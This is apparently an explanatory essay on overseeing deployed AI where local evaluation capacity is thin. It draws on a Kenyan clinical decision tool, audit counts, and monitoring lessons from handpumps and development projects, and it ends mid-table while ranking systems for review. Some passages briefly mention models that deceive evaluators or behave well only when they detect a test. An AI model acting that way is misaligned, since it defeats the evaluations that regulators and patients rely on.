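# Safety oversight of AI systems where local evaluation capacity is thin

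## What oversight requires and where capacity is missing

Overseeing an AI system means finding out whether it is safe for the people it affects, and changing or stopping it when it is not. In much of the world, the hospitals, ministries, schools and farm services that use AI get it from companies abroad, while the public bodies that ought to check it have few staff, little data and little legal power over the companies that build it. Local evaluation capacity is the staff, data, money, access and legal power a country has to test a system and act on the result. Deployment is well ahead of this capacity. Bishop (2026) reported in *Gates Foundation bets $1B on AI to boost global health* that the Gates Foundation alone will put at least $1 billion over two years into AI tools for health workers, farmers and teachers.

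AI Consult, a tool used by Penda Health, a chain of 16 primary care clinics in Nairobi, shows who takes part in such a deployment. The clinics record more than 1,000 visits a day. Clinical officers, who have three years of training and a supervised internship, see most of the patients, often with no senior colleague to ask. While an officer types notes into the electronic record, a large language model (a program trained on large amounts of text to write text in response to instructions) reviews them in the background and returns a colour. Green means no concern, yellow offers advice the officer may open or ignore, and red shows a warning the officer must acknowledge before continuing. The American company OpenAI built the model, GPT-4o. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) describes the design. Michigan Public's *This AI tool promises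 a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians* (2026) recounts a visit in which an officer attributed a four-month-old boy's fever to a cold until a yellow prompt led her to check his heart. She heard a murmur, and a specialist confirmed a heart defect.

The vendor is the company that builds or supplies the AI system or the model inside it. AI Consult has two vendors, OpenAI and the firm behind Easy Clinic, the cloud-hosted record system in which the tool runs. Penda is the deployer, the organisation that uses the system on people. The Gates Foundation is a funder and financed a later randomised trial, which the health nonprofit PATH sponsored. Regulators are the public bodies with authority over such systems. Kenya's Ministry of Health, its Digital Health Agency and Nairobi County approved the first study of the tool, as did a research ethics committee. The people affected are the patients and,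 to a lesser degree, the officers whose notes the tool marks.

An auditor is an outsider who examines a particular system in a structured way, and nobody in Nairobi quite fits that description. Penda and OpenAI staff wrote the first study with a co-author from Nairobi County, one of the bodies that approved it. *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, by Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, reports the trial, which brought in researchers from a Kenyan institute and a British university and had six Kenyan family physicians grade the notes independently. Penda and PATH staff also co-wrote that paper. The deployment is well studied, but some of the people checking it are also among those being checked.

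### Four numbers for describing errors

Many of the systems that need oversight flag people as ill, at risk, eligible or suspect. Four numbers describe how well they do this. For example, *Open Veins of AI Auditing* (Galdon Clavell and Magaard, 2026) describes a national model in Latin America that scores 3.9 million children each month. The model predicts whether a child will enter a protection programme that involves separation from the family. Roughly 3 in 1,000 children do, and the model identifies 73% of them. Local offices get alerts for the children with the highest scores, which most naturally means the top 5%. For a group of 100,000 children, this gives the following numbers.

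| Term | Meaning | Among 100,000 children |
|---|---|---|
| Prevalence | Share of the tested population that has the condition | 300, or 0.3% |
| Sensitivity (detection rate) | Share of true cases that the system catches | 219 of 300, or 73% |
| Specificity | Share of people without the condition whom the system correctly leaves unflagged | 94,919 of 99,700, or about 95% |
| Positive predictive value | Share of flagged people who are true cases | 219 of 5,000, or about 4% |

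The last two rows are calculated from the auditors' figures, not published by them, and they show why the choice of metric matters. Even with a specificity of 95%, about 22 of every 23 alerts would concern a child who is never separated. The model's headline figure was an "area under the curve" of 0.94, which is the chance that it scores a randomly chosen true case above a randomly chosen child who is not one. That figure describes ranking across all possible cut-offs, but a caseworker uses only one, the threshold above which the system raises an alert. At the threshold in use, the model missed about one true case in four.

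Positive predictive value changes with prevalence even when the system stays the same. If separations were ten times as common, the same sensitivity and specificity would give a value of about 32%. The value can also differ sharply between groups. Galdon Clavell and Magaard report an audit of Robot Laura, a program that warns Brazilian hospitals when a patient may be deteriorating. Of the patients aged 18 to 39 whom it flagged, 67.9% of the men were true cases, compared with 39.3% of the women.

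### Why approval before launch is not enough

An approval applies to a system as it was on a given date, with particular users and patients, and all of these change. The first version of AI Consult, from February 2024, ran only when a clinician pressed a button. Penda's quality team reviewed 100 randomly chosen cases and found no unsafe responses. Penda then rebuilt the tool, and since January 2025 it has run automatically at every visit. In the later trial, an expert panel reviewed 1,000 outputs, all tied to red alerts, and rated 11 (1.1%) unsafe and inappropriate and another 31 somewhat unsafe and inappropriate. The two reviews used different reviewers and different kinds of cases, so they do not prove that the tool got worse. But the first version's result was no evidence about the second, so the rebuilt tool needed a new review.

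A version change is any alteration of the model, prompt, data source or threshold after an assessment. Some are easy to miss. In early testing, the red alerts fired too often over missing details in the patient's history, and Penda fixed this by rewording the instructions to the model. This changed the point at which a warning appeared, but not the model or the screen. Penda also kept adjusting the tool on live visits during the opening weeks of its first study. The design also lets Penda replace the model with another company's.

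Users change as well. During the first study, the share of visits in which the tool's first response was red fell from 45% to 35% among officers who had it. Korom and colleagues attribute the drop to officers learning to avoid the errors. This is good for care, but it means that an alert rate measured in the first month would mislead anyone planning for the sixth. The population could change too. PATH's chief AI officer wants to take the tool to health systems around the world, but its prompt contains Kenyan clinical guidelines and Penda's own protocols.

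These are the reasons for post-deployment monitoring, which means repeatedly checking a system's behaviour and effects after it enters use. Nicholas Okumu, a surgeon at Kenyatta National Hospital who was not involved in the trial, told Michigan Public that approved AI "can still cause harm, so oversight has to stay active".

### The parts of capacity

*Closing the AI Assurance Divide*, a policy brief by Dias based on interviews with 20 practitioners in Asia, Latin America and Africa, groups the shortages into time, infrastructure, cost and skills, and also describes legal and political obstacles. An office deciding about a particular system needs staff, data, access to the system, money, legal power, and the ability to act on a finding. These are poor substitutes for each other. For example, a regulator can do little if it has a skilled statistician or the right to see the system, but not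 both.

Preparing a test takes more staff time than people expect. Dias describes how evaluators in India adapted an American test of social bias, which has no questions about caste. Before they could run the first experiment, they had to check the existing questions by hand, have annotators verify the new ones, translate the set into seven languages, have translators check the translations and devise new scoring measures. To save labour, evaluators often use an LLM judge, a large language model that grades the outputs of another model, but the judge also needs supervision. In Penda's first study, physicians' ratings showed 13% fewer treatment errors among officers with the tool, while ratings by the LLM judge GPT-4.1 showed 22% fewer. One way to catch such differences is a back-check, in which an independent person repeats part of a reviewer's work to check its accuracy.

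Collecting more records of the same kind will not fill every gap in the data. The builders of the child-welfare model excluded children aged 16 and 17, and children without information on their parents, from its training and testing data, but the model still scores them every month. Many migrant children have no national identification number, so they are probably under-represented in the registries too. If a regulator tested the model against those same registries, the test would have the same gaps.

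Access often depends on the deployer's goodwill. Amnesty International tried to audit Samagra Vedika, a system in the Indian state of Telangana that links records about the same person, but could not get access. It published its method and its human rights findings instead. Evaluators without access can sometimes reconstruct a model, but only if its methodology has been published. Researchers at the University of Buenos Aires did this with a model that predicted adolescent pregnancy in Salta, Argentina, and found contaminated training data.

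All of this costs money, including the tests themselves, since querying a closed commercial model at scale can cost thousands of dollars. Galdon Clavell and Magaard argue that the whole gap is fundamentally one of funding. Brazil's national AI plan commits about $4.25 billion through 2028, and they calculate that less than 0.5% of it goes to oversight and governance, which would be at most about $21 million.

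Legal power is weaker across borders. If the documentation is in one country, the training process in a second and the affected children in a third, each company or agency can truthfully say that another is responsible. A country that makes up a small part of the vendor's market also has little bargaining power.

Oversight also requires someone able to act on what an evaluation finds. The auditors of the child-welfare model delivered their report in March 2020, but the institutions that commissioned it never published it, so nobody outside knows whether anything changed. In Buenos Aires, a constitutional lawsuit led a court to order technical examinations of a facial recognition system meant for finding fugitives. The examinations showed that officials had run searches on more than 15,000 people who were not on the fugitive list, and the system was ruled unconstitutional. The technical work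 in the child-welfare audit was at least as thorough, but only the Buenos Aires examinations had a court behind them. Sometimes the missing capacity is more basic, as when a landslide warning appears on a dashboard but nobody can take it to the village and get people out.

### How large the gap is

In a 2024 paper on Latin American welfare states, Smart analysed 234 public algorithms. Galdon Clavell and Magaard compare that number with their own count of published audits. They found fewer than twenty in ten years across Africa, Latin America, the Caribbean, South Asia and Southeast Asia combined. They count only structured, independent assessments of a specific system, deployed or close to deployment, that examine training data, model behaviour or impacts and produce documented findings. They exclude journalism, advocacy, policy mapping and national readiness studies. They include both second-party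 audits, which outsiders carry out with the audited organisation's cooperation, and third-party audits, which outsiders carry out without it.

Both authors disclose that they write for Eticas, an auditing firm, and that Galdon Clavell is president of the International Association of Algorithmic Auditors. Their main recommendation, that funders should require independent evaluation, would bring work to firms like theirs. The strict rule also makes the number small, because it leaves out more than a dozen assessments by GobLab, a university group in Chile, and thirteen lighter assessments by Eticas itself in Africa and the Asia-Pacific region. Including them would more than double the total. On the other hand, the paper describes only eight audits individually. Two of those never became public, and three concern commercial face and speech software in India, not public systems. "Fewer than twenty"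 therefore looks like a fair upper limit on a strict reading.

The figure of 234 is out of date. *Report of AI Repositories v. 2.0* (Gutiérrez, Castellanos-Sánchez and colleagues, 2025) listed 772 public-sector AI systems in 25 countries and territories of Latin America and the Caribbean, 730 of them active. By March 2026, the same project at the Universidad de los Andes had recorded more than 1,000 systems in 27 countries, though some of that growth must come from better searching. These figures can't give a ratio of audits to systems, because the systems are in one region and the audits in several, but any sensible correction leaves most known systems without a published audit. Gutiérrez and colleagues also found public information on results for only 23% of the 400 automated decision systems recorded in Colombia.

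WHO's *Critical call* (2024) gives a second measure of capacity, pooling two surveys of medical device regulators in Africa that ran from November 2019 to March 2020 and from July to August 2023. Of the 40 regulators that replied, 11 (27.5%) reported a full set of elements for post-market surveillance, the tracking of devices after sale, and 12 (30%) reported no such system. Twenty-one had no published national law that set up a framework for devices. Twenty-six had a system for reporting serious adverse events, the nearest medical equivalent of AI incidents (events in which an AI system caused or nearly caused harm).

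These are self-reports about devices of every kind, from syringes to software, and some are almost seven years old. Namibia is listed both among the eleven countries with full surveillance and among the three that said they had no device authority, so the true share with full surveillance may be lower than 27.5%. The same survey also covered reliance, in which a regulator uses another regulator's assessment but remains responsible for its own decision. It found that twelve regulators have a legal provision for reliance and apply it, and that five more practise reliance without one.

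The offices that national AI strategies promised are further behind. Chowdhury and Das, both former civil servants in Bangladesh, checked on several in April 2026 for their paper *Developing countries are writing AI laws they cannot enforce* (2026). Ghana launched its strategy in October 2023 and the cabinet approved it in February 2026, but the Responsible AI Office it describes does not exist. Neither does the AI Ethics Council in Indonesia's 2020 strategy. Bangladesh's new policy proposes seven regulatory bodies. Chowdhury and Das expect one of them, the data governance authority, to start with about a dozen officials on loan from another department, most without a background in machine learning.

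Rwanda's Responsible AI Office has not opened either. The national policy needs an estimated $76.5 million over five years, and as of 2023 it had $1.2 million. allAfrica's *What Major Projects Are Funded By Bill Gates in Rwanda?* (2026) includes Horizon 1000, a $50 million health initiative of the Gates Foundation and OpenAI. The policy budget covers much besides oversight, so comparing the two sums gives only a rough guide to priorities. Rwanda is also one of the eleven countries that reported full surveillance of medical devices, so it may still be able to follow up a faulty diagnostic tool without the AI office.

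Rich countries often lack capacity too. Only eight of the 27 EU member states had formally designated bodies to enforce the AI Act by the August 2025 deadline, according to Chowdhury and Das. New York City has required employers to commission yearly bias audits of hiring algorithms, but fewer than 5% of the employers covered published one. In any country, a town council or small hospital that buys a scoring tool from a large vendor may have no statistician, no right to inspect the model and no budget for a test. In a rich country, though, it can usually get outside help. A British government study in 2024 identified 524 firms in the United Kingdom that sell AI assurance, which are services that check whether AI systems deserve trust.

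### What "safety" should cover

How alarming this looks depends partly on what safety means. In one usage, it concerns whether frontier models, the most capable general-purpose systems, could help someone build a biological weapon or mount a cyberattack, and whether they could deceive their evaluators or act beyond human control. The government AI safety institutes work mainly on these questions. Orembo (2026), in *Why the Global AI Safety Agenda Cannot See African Harms*, calls these model risks and contrasts them with deployment risks, which arise when a system meets particular institutions and people. Examples include credit scoring that shuts out informal workers, automated welfare decisions that can't be appealed, and medical translation into a language in which nobody tested the model. Orembo cites a UN scientific panel's preliminary report, which pointed to machine translations that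 rendered antibiotics as insecticides.

Orembo accepts that the frontier concerns are legitimate but argues that they get disproportionate attention, and that people too easily assume a model that passes every frontier evaluation is safe everywhere. Such a model can still do harm where the language, records or courts differ from what its testers assumed. Galdon Clavell and Magaard are harsher, writing that the new institutes have no tools for AI as it is today.

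The institutes also have good reason to specialise to some extent in frontier risks. A country that hosts no AI laboratory is still exposed to a pathogen or a cyberattack that a model helped to produce, and few organisations anywhere can test for such risks. Specialisation is also reasonable given the institutes' average budgets of around $10 million and staffs of a few dozen. *Toward an African Agenda for AI Safety* (Segun, Adams and colleagues, 2025), by researchers and practitioners from Africa, reports that only 26.8% of the states it measured showed any concrete activity on safety, accuracy or reliability. It treats frontier risks as universal, if unequally spread, but also lists election deepfakes, lost jobs, scarce computing power and the environmental impact of data centres. All of these may deserve a government's attention, but a dozen seconded officials could not build a programme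 of checks around such a list.

The two usages call for tests in different places. The location of Penda's clinics affects whether GPT-4o misreads a clinical officer's shorthand, but not whether it could help a terrorist. A testing institute in London or Washington has little reason to investigate the shorthand. The distinction is imperfect, since a model that behaved well only when it detected a test would make a local evaluation as unreliable as a foreign one. Still, a health regulator in Nairobi with time for one investigation would do better to test whether the model misreads the shorthand.

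## What earlier development technology projects showed about monitoring

Few regulators have monitored an AI system for long where local evaluation capacity is thin. But aid agencies have decades of experience with other technology that outsiders installed and local people had to maintain, such as water pumps, hospital equipment and government databases. Researchers have also tested different ways to monitor such projects, sometimes in large randomised trials.

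### Handpumps in Rwanda

A handpump, which draws groundwater with a lever, may supply 250 people. Since the late 1970s, donors have usually installed the pump and handed it to the village, which is supposed to collect fees and arrange repairs. This arrangement has worked poorly. Thomson's *Remote monitoring of rural water systems* cites an estimate that a quarter of the handpumps in sub-Saharan Africa are out of order at any time, down from a third a decade earlier.

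In Rwanda, the charity Living Water International looked after 324 handpumps but did not know how many worked. It expected about 25% to be broken, but a 2014 survey found that 44% were. One reason was that villagers often didn't report broken pumps, because foreigners had installed them and the villagers did not see reporting as their job, according to *Portland State University* (Cohen, 2016), a case study for the mobile industry association GSMA, which funded the project.

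Engineers at Portland State University in the United States put sensors in 181 of the pumps. Each sensor detected movement and water pressure and sent its data over the mobile network at midnight. Software classified a pump as working if people had used it more than 100 times in 24 hours, doubtful if they had used it 10 to 100 times, and broken if they had used it fewer than 10 times. If a sensor sent nothing for seven days, the software listed the sensor itself as faulty.

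*Evaluating Cellular Instrumentation on Rural Handpumps to Improve Service Delivery* (Nagel, Beach and colleagues, 2015) reports a seven-month comparison of three ways of organising repairs. Every pump had a sensor, so the researchers could measure breakdowns the same way under each model, but only the managers of the "ambulance" model could see the data. The times to a first repair attempt come from an independent review, *Remote Monitoring of Handpump Functionality* (The Water Institute at UNC, 2018).

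| | Nominal | Circuit rider | Ambulance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pumps | 84 | 50 | 47 |
| How mechanics learned of a fault | Complaints and chance visits | Routine rounds | Sensor alerts |
| Who went | Two mechanics with a pickup truck and other duties | One mechanic per district, on a motorcycle | Two dedicated mechanics with a pickup truck |
| Share of time pumps worked | 68% | 73% | 91% |
| Median days to attempted repair | 143 | 40 | 20 |
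| Median days to successful repair | 152 | 57 | 21 |

The ambulance model's lead in working time was statistically significant. The five points between the circuit riders and the nominal model were not.

The ambulance pumps had their own repair team as well as sensors, so the sensors alone may not explain their results. As The Water Institute at UNC points out, no other group had mechanics who only responded to breakdowns, so the study can't show what the same team would have achieved if villagers had sent it text messages instead. The researchers also assigned the pumps mainly by location and mobile coverage rather than at random, and the nominal model ran at least partly in a different area from the other two.

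Equipment made a large difference to repair times. Ambulance mechanics typically finished a repair about a day after the first attempt. For circuit riders the gap was more than two weeks, partly because their motorcycles couldn't carry the heavier parts and tools, so they had to wait about a week for another team's truck. A sensor would not have shortened that wait. A cleaner trial would have used the same mechanics and truck for two groups of pumps, with sensor alerts for only one group.

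The university's laboratory had also developed the sensors it was testing, and a company spun off from it was selling them. This does not discredit the results, but the costs should be examined closely. Each sensor cost $500 and was expected to last two years, with another $115 a year for servicing. Cohen reports that the three models cost nearly the same, between $2,508 and $2,611 per pump for each year of working time. Most of this is the cost of the pump itself, which is $1,500 a year divided by the share of time it worked. Without the pump, Cohen's figures come to about $910 for the ambulance model, $555 for the circuit riders and $287 for the nominal model. The totals that include the pump suit a donor deciding whether to install more pumps or look after the old ones. For a district that already has the pumps and a fixed repair budget, the ambulance model would cost about three times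 as much as the nominal model it had before.

### Was it the sensor or the mechanic?

A trial in Kenya comes closer to separating the two. *From Rights to Results in Rural Water Services* (2014) describes a repair service that a University of Oxford team set up in 2013 for the 66 handpumps of Kyuso district. A local mechanic had a motorbike and a stock of common parts, and villages paid nothing for one year. At some pumps, a transmitter in the handle alerted the team to faults. At the others, a sticker gave users a number to call. The paper reports that the average repair time fell from 27 days before the trial to 2.6 days during it.

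The average exaggerates the change somewhat. The earlier figure is based on what people at 21 pumps remembered, and a few pumps that had been broken for a year or more raised it. The median fell from six days to one. There was also no control group. But the same mechanic served both sets of pumps in the trial, so comparing them is informative. Repairs took 2.0 days on average where a transmitter reported the fault and 3.7 days where users called. On these figures, the repair service without sensors accounts for about 23 of the 25 days saved at the pumps with transmitters.

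Money explains much of this. Before the trial, 40% of breakdowns lasted longer because the village had to raise funds, which took 18 days on average. A free service removed that delay with or without sensors. The supply of parts also mattered, since every repair that took more than 12 days during the trial needed a major component that the project did not stock in Kyuso.

The sensors had some advantages. The mechanic made twice as many repairs at the pumps with transmitters, perhaps because users elsewhere left some faults unreported. At least eight of the stickers had disappeared by the end, and nobody knows when. On the other hand, some users called about faults before their pump stopped working altogether, and a sensor looking for a sharp fall in use could easily have missed those faults. Collecting and sending the data took 27% of the running costs, or about $34 per pump a year.

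Thomson, whose group at Oxford ran the Kenyan trial, accepts that the phone-in pumps did almost as well, but he still argues for sensors for two reasons. Even a few days of drinking dirty water may undo much of the health benefit of a clean source, so eliminating the last day or two of delay could matter more than eliminating the first twenty. Sensor records also give funders evidence that a repair company did its work. A health ministry might reasonably pay for sensors for the health benefit.

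These trials support the view that monitoring helps when someone is paid and able to respond. They show that a responsive repair service works with or without sensors. But neither trial tried sensors with the old, slow repair arrangements, so the claim that monitoring achieves little on its own remains an inference. Evidence on that claim might have come from charity: water, which had 3,065 water systems under remote monitoring in Ethiopia and Malawi in September 2020. Of the 184 that were not working, Thomson reports that 113 had been broken for over a year, which would be a striking case of leaving known faults unrepaired. But he also gives a median downtime of 15 to 30 days, and the two figures can't describe the same pumps.

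### Designs that did not fit

Portland State also planned to transfer the Rwandan sensors to the government, which would pay for the data and use it in planning. Officials were enthusiastic throughout, but the transfer had not happened when the pilot ended, and the charity paid to keep the sensors running for another five months.

*Failure, Success and Improvisation of Information Systems Projects in Developing Countries*, by Richard Heeks, analyses such failures in terms of a design-reality gap, the mismatch between what a system's design assumes and its users' real situation. Heeks compares the two on seven dimensions: information, technology, work processes, objectives and values, staff and skills, management structures, and other resources such as money and time. A wider gap makes failure more likely. He singles out three risky situations: a system designed for one country is used in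 a very different one, a system built on technical logic is introduced into an organisation that runs on politics and habit, or a system designed for companies is used in a public body.

The Rwanda project had gaps in several of the seven dimensions. The first was technology. The engineers had tested the sensors in Portland, but in Rwanda the mobile signal was too weak from inside a pump head. They moved the antennas outside, where water leaked in at the joint and curious children damaged them. Batteries that should have lasted 6 to 18 months lasted 3 to 6. This led to a gap in information, because the sensors had to save power and could no longer measure how much water people pumped. There was also a gap in resources, because the design assumed the government could pay for a data service, but Rwanda's government depended heavily on foreign aid.

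The engineers narrowed the technical gap with sealant, better batteries and eventually a new sensor. Heeks calls such local adjustment improvisation and considers it the main way to rescue a project. But technical fixes could not put the sensors in the government's budget, so the company turned to aid agencies and charities as customers. By October 2015, the company and the university had $2 million in contracts. The plan for Rwanda to run its own monitoring failed, even though the sensors succeeded as a product.

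One weakness of the theory is that somebody can find a gap to blame after any failure. It is more useful as a list of questions to ask before signing a contract. Even then, a good fit does not guarantee success. Masiero's *The Origins of Failure* examines systems that were well implemented and appeared to match their users' view of reality, yet disappointed their most important stakeholders.

### Donated medical equipment

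Hospitals have had similar problems with donated machines. *Beyond good intentions* (Howie et al., 2008) investigated oxygen concentrators that a referral hospital in the Gambia had accepted in 2000 and later put in storage. The machines were permanently unusable because they needed a different voltage and frequency from the country's mains supply. Asking the hospital's maintenance department a single question before shipping would have prevented this.

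Perry and Malkin (2011), in *Effectiveness of medical equipment donations to improve health systems*, examined hospital inventories from 16 countries and found that 38.3% of 112,040 pieces of equipment were out of service. The main causes were lack of training, poor equipment management and unreliable infrastructure. The inventories covered all equipment, donated or not, so the figure isn't a failure rate for donations.

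*Evidence-based approach to the maintenance of laboratory and medical equipment in resource-poor settings* (Malkin and Keane, 2010) tested the common explanation that equipment stays broken for lack of spare parts and highly trained technicians. Engineers and engineering students tried to repair 2,529 broken machines in 60 hospitals, using only materials they could find locally, and got 1,821 (72%) working again. In a quarter of the repairs with adequate records, the problem was installation or how staff used the machine, which a clear manual and a day of training might have prevented. About two thirds of the broken machines needed only skills from a list of 107 basic skills, far fewer than a biomedical technician learns.

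The study counted machines that returned to service, and some may have failed again later. It still suggests that a hospital would often gain more from a person with modest general skills on site than from a specialist abroad. The remaining 28% show that local skill has limits, as it did in Kyuso, where the mechanic made repairs quickly until he needed a part that nobody had stocked.

### Who should do the watching

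The people in charge of these projects mostly wanted them to work. The choice of who monitors a project matters more when officials or staff may prefer that nobody checks. Development agencies have often favoured monitoring by the people a project serves, since they are already there and suffer when it goes wrong.

Olken (2007), in *Monitoring Corruption*, compared this approach with government audits in 608 Indonesian villages. Each village was about to build a road with a public grant, and project officials could steal by billing for materials or labour they never bought. Randomly chosen villages learned before construction that the national audit agency would certainly inspect them and that the auditors would read their findings aloud at an open village meeting. In the other villages, the chance of an audit was about 4%.

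A separate random draw tested participation in the meetings where project officials account for their spending. Some villages received 300 or 500 invitations, because Javanese villagers consider it rude to attend without one. Others received the invitations with an anonymous comment form attached, and an enumerator read a summary of the comments at the meeting.

Olken calculated how much money had gone missing by comparing each village's accounts with his own estimate of what its road had cost. Engineers dug ten holes in every road to measure the layers of sand, rock and gravel, while surveyors asked suppliers about prices and workers about wages. Some material is always lost, even in honest construction, so he also had four short test roads built to measure that loss.

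Audits reduced the share of road spending that was unaccounted for by about eight percentage points, from 27.7% to 19.2%. The estimate is fairly robust, although one version of the analysis puts the effect for the road alone at 4.8 points, which could be due to chance. The engineers took their measurements before the final audits, and villages already audited during construction did no better than the others, so the change in behaviour came mostly from the prospect of an audit.

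The invitations raised attendance by about 40%, but participation had little effect on missing money overall. Invitations reduced the theft of wages but not of materials, which made up about three quarters of spending. Olken suggests that workers had a personal reason to check their own pay, while everyone could leave checking the materials to others. Comment forms helped only where schools distributed them without the village leadership's involvement.

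Audits had limits too. The auditors found problems in 90% of villages, but these were mostly procedural, such as missing receipts, and rarely proof of theft. Almost 20% of spending still went missing. Officials facing an audit also gave more project jobs to their relatives, which the auditors did not check. Thomson has a similar concern that pump repairers paid by hours of working time would concentrate on whatever earns the payment. The Indonesian auditors did not depend on the villages for their income, but in a later experiment in Gujarat, factories chose and paid the environmental auditors who inspected them.

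At first, the results from Uganda seemed much better for citizens. In *Power to the People*, Björkman and Svensson (2009) studied 50 rural health centres and randomly chose half for community monitoring. Residents and staff received report cards on their centre's performance, met separately and together, and agreed on a plan for improving it. After a year, deaths of children under five were about a third lower than in the comparison communities, and more people used the centres. VoxDev's *Does bottom-up accountability work?* adds that staff were absent less often and that a follow-up still found benefits four years after the programme began.

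Raffler, Posner and Parkerson (2026), in *Can Citizen Pressure Be Induced to Improve Public Service Provision?*, tested a programme modelled on that one at a much larger scale. According to Innovations for Poverty Action's *Bottom Up Accountability Health Care* (2018), the trial ran from 2014 to 2017 and covered 376 health centres and 14,609 households in 16 districts. Treatment quality and patient satisfaction improved modestly, but Raffler and colleagues found no effect on child mortality, other health outcomes or how many people used the centres. They also found no evidence that citizens monitored or sanctioned health workers more than before, so citizen pressure probably did not cause the improvement in treatment.

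Both results could be correct for their time. Raffler and colleagues stress that results depend heavily on health conditions at the start, which can change within a country over time. But the later trial deserves more weight as a guide to what a new programme would achieve, because it had more than seven times as many centres as the earlier one, which had only 50. In a trial that small, chance can produce a large apparent effect on something as rare as a child's death.

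The Indian state of Telangana asked much less of its citizens. In 2018 it gave 5.7 million farmers cheques worth nearly a billion dollars in total to help them buy seed and other supplies. Local officials had to deliver the cheques. *Improving Last-Mile Service Delivery Using Phone-Based Monitoring* (Muralidharan, Niehaus and colleagues, 2021) describes an experiment in which officials in randomly selected areas learned that a call centre would phone farmers and ask about delivery. This reduced the number of farmers who never received their money by 7.8%.

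The effect is small in absolute terms, since most farmers got their cheques anyway, but the monitoring cost only 3.6 cents for each additional dollar delivered. Farmers only had to answer the phone and report something they knew for certain, without attending a meeting or confronting anyone. Officials knew in advance that the farmers would be asked.

An office with little money could copy that arrangement more easily than the Ugandan one. It could announce checks in advance, have outsiders carry them out, and ask the people affected only about what they have seen themselves. It would still need engineers, or their equivalent, to check what those people cannot see.

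### How far the comparison with AI holds

Much of this applies to AI. A clinic that finds an error in its software needs someone with the time and authority to act on it, just as a village needs a mechanic. Staff may also not report faults in a system they see as the vendor's, as happened with villagers who saw the pumps as the foreigners'. Suppliers can also cause problems by discontinuing a product. During the Rwandan project, a manufacturer stopped making the part that held the SIM card, and the engineers had to redesign the circuit board. A hospital faces similar work when a vendor withdraws the version of a model that the hospital has tested.

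The comparison weakens when it comes to repair. The mechanic in Kyuso could replace a worn seal himself, but a clinic can't retrain a model that belongs to a company abroad. It can reword the instructions, as Penda Health did when its red alerts fired too often, change a threshold, restrict what staff use the tool for, or switch it off. It depends on the vendor for anything else. An oversight office that copies the Kenyan approach therefore needs both a contract that obliges the vendor to respond and a local person who can make the changes possible on site.

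Pumps and AI models also fail differently. Pumps wear out one at a time, so the mechanic in Kyuso could look after 66 of them and be busy only about half the time. The trial's financial case depends on this, because villages that pool their repair costs share the risk, as in any insurance scheme. A faulty update to an AI model can affect every clinic that uses it on the same morning, and pooling does little when all the members are hit at once. The update can be withdrawn just as quickly, without a truck or spare parts, but only if someone has noticed the fault.

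The hardest part of monitoring an AI system is noticing its errors, because a wrong answer often looks exactly like a right one. When a pump breaks, everyone who came for water knows it. The sensor only reports the failure to someone far away, which is why a phone number on a sticker worked nearly as well. But if Penda's tool shows green for a child with a heart defect, the clinical officer sees no reason to question it and the mother has nothing to report. Complaint channels miss errors that nobody notices. Counting how often people use the tool, as the sensors counted strokes of the handle, would reveal an outage but not a wrong answer.

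Handpumps have a fault of this kind too, because they pump contaminated water as easily as clean water, and the sensors in both countries would have recorded the pump as working. In Kyuso, 86% of households thought their water was safe to drink, although a third said they boiled or chlorinated it. Finding out whether the water was safe would have required a laboratory test.

Olken's road study is a better model for catching errors like these than the pump monitoring. The amount of rock under a finished road isn't visible from the surface, so engineers dug at randomly selected spots, including places where the surface looked perfect. They had first built test roads to learn what measurements to expect from an honestly built road. Penda could similarly have experienced clinicians review a random sample of visits, including those where the light stayed green.

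## Deciding what to check locally and what to accept from other regulators

Having clinicians review a random sample of visits, including those that got a green light, would take many hours for a single tool. An office responsible for dozens of systems can't do this for all of them. It needs to know which systems exist, choose the few that most need its own review, and use other regulators' work where it applies.

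### Making an inventory

For an office with a few hundred hours a year, a plain list of the AI systems in use is a better start than the national risk assessment Dias recommends beginning with, which would draw on historians, sociologists and affected communities as well as engineers. The list takes little time to make, and a risk assessment without one is partly guesswork. The table shows what to record for an invented program that looks for signs of tuberculosis in chest X-rays.

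| What to record | Example entry |
|---|---|
| Owner: the person who can switch it off | Manager of the district tuberculosis programme |
| Vendor | A European company, through a local distributor |
| Version, threshold and last change | Version 3.2, flags scores above 0.60, updated in March |
| Population | 60,000 adults a year at 14 clinics |
| Decision affected | Flagged people get a sputum test; the rest go home |
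| Earlier assessments | European certificate for version 3.0, for use alongside a radiologist |

The entry on the decision should cover the people a system clears as well as those it flags. Here, the laboratory will correct most false alarms, but a patient the system wrongly clears will go home untreated.

Owners won't declare everything, sometimes because they don't know that a product contains AI, so an office can also check licences. South Africa's health products regulator, SAHPRA, has not begun registering individual devices. But under its *Regulatory Requirements of Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning (AI/ML) Enabled Medical Devices* (2025), a company that imports or makes devices needs a licence and must list the devices to get one. Outside health care, an office can search procurement contracts, invoices for cloud services and funders' grant announcements.

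None of these records will show that a nurse is asking a chatbot on her own phone about drug doses. The office has to ask staff what they use and promise not to punish them for the answer. Public registers won't help much either. HealthAI, a Geneva-based agency that helps governments regulate medical AI, is setting up a global directory of AI health tools (Leal, Kohan and Yap, *AI Governance in Health*, 2025), but it will cover only registered products.

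An office can roughly estimate how many AI systems it has missed by comparing two searches. Suppose procurement records list 30 systems, a staff survey finds 20, and 12 appear in both. The survey found 12 of the 30 procured systems, or 40%. If it also found 40% of all systems, the total is 20 divided by 0.4, or 50. The office knows of 38, so about 12 are still missing. Ecologists use this method to estimate fish populations. It assumes that the two searches are independent. Large official systems are likely to appear in both, which makes the estimate too low, so 50 is probably closer to a minimum.

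### Ranking five systems with 400 hours

How much attention a system deserves depends on how many people it affects, how badly an error could hurt them, whether anyone could undo the harm, and whether a human would catch the error before it caused harm. A simple method scores each factor from 1 to 3 and multiplies the scores.

For people affected, 1 means fewer than 10,000 a year, 2 means 10,000 to 100,000, and 3 means more. For severity, 1 is an inconvenience, 2 is lost income or schooling, and 3 is death or serious injury. For reversibility, 1 is harm that staff can quickly correct, 2 is harm that leaves some lasting damage, and 3 is permanent harm. For human checks, 1 means someone reviews every output and could see a mistake, 2 means someone might notice, and 3 means probably nobody would.

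The five systems and the staff hours below are invented. The office has 400 staff hours for the year. It spends 40 on the inventory and keeps 40 for emergencies, which leaves 320.

| System | People a year | Severity | Hard to reverse | Hard to catch | Score | Hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model that decides who gets cash transfers | 200,000 (3) | 2 | 2 | 3 | 36 | 120 |
| Tuberculosis X-ray program | 60,000 (2) | 3 | 2 | 3 | 36 | 90 |
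| Farming advice by text message | 500,000 (3) | 2 | 2 | 2 | 24 | 45 |
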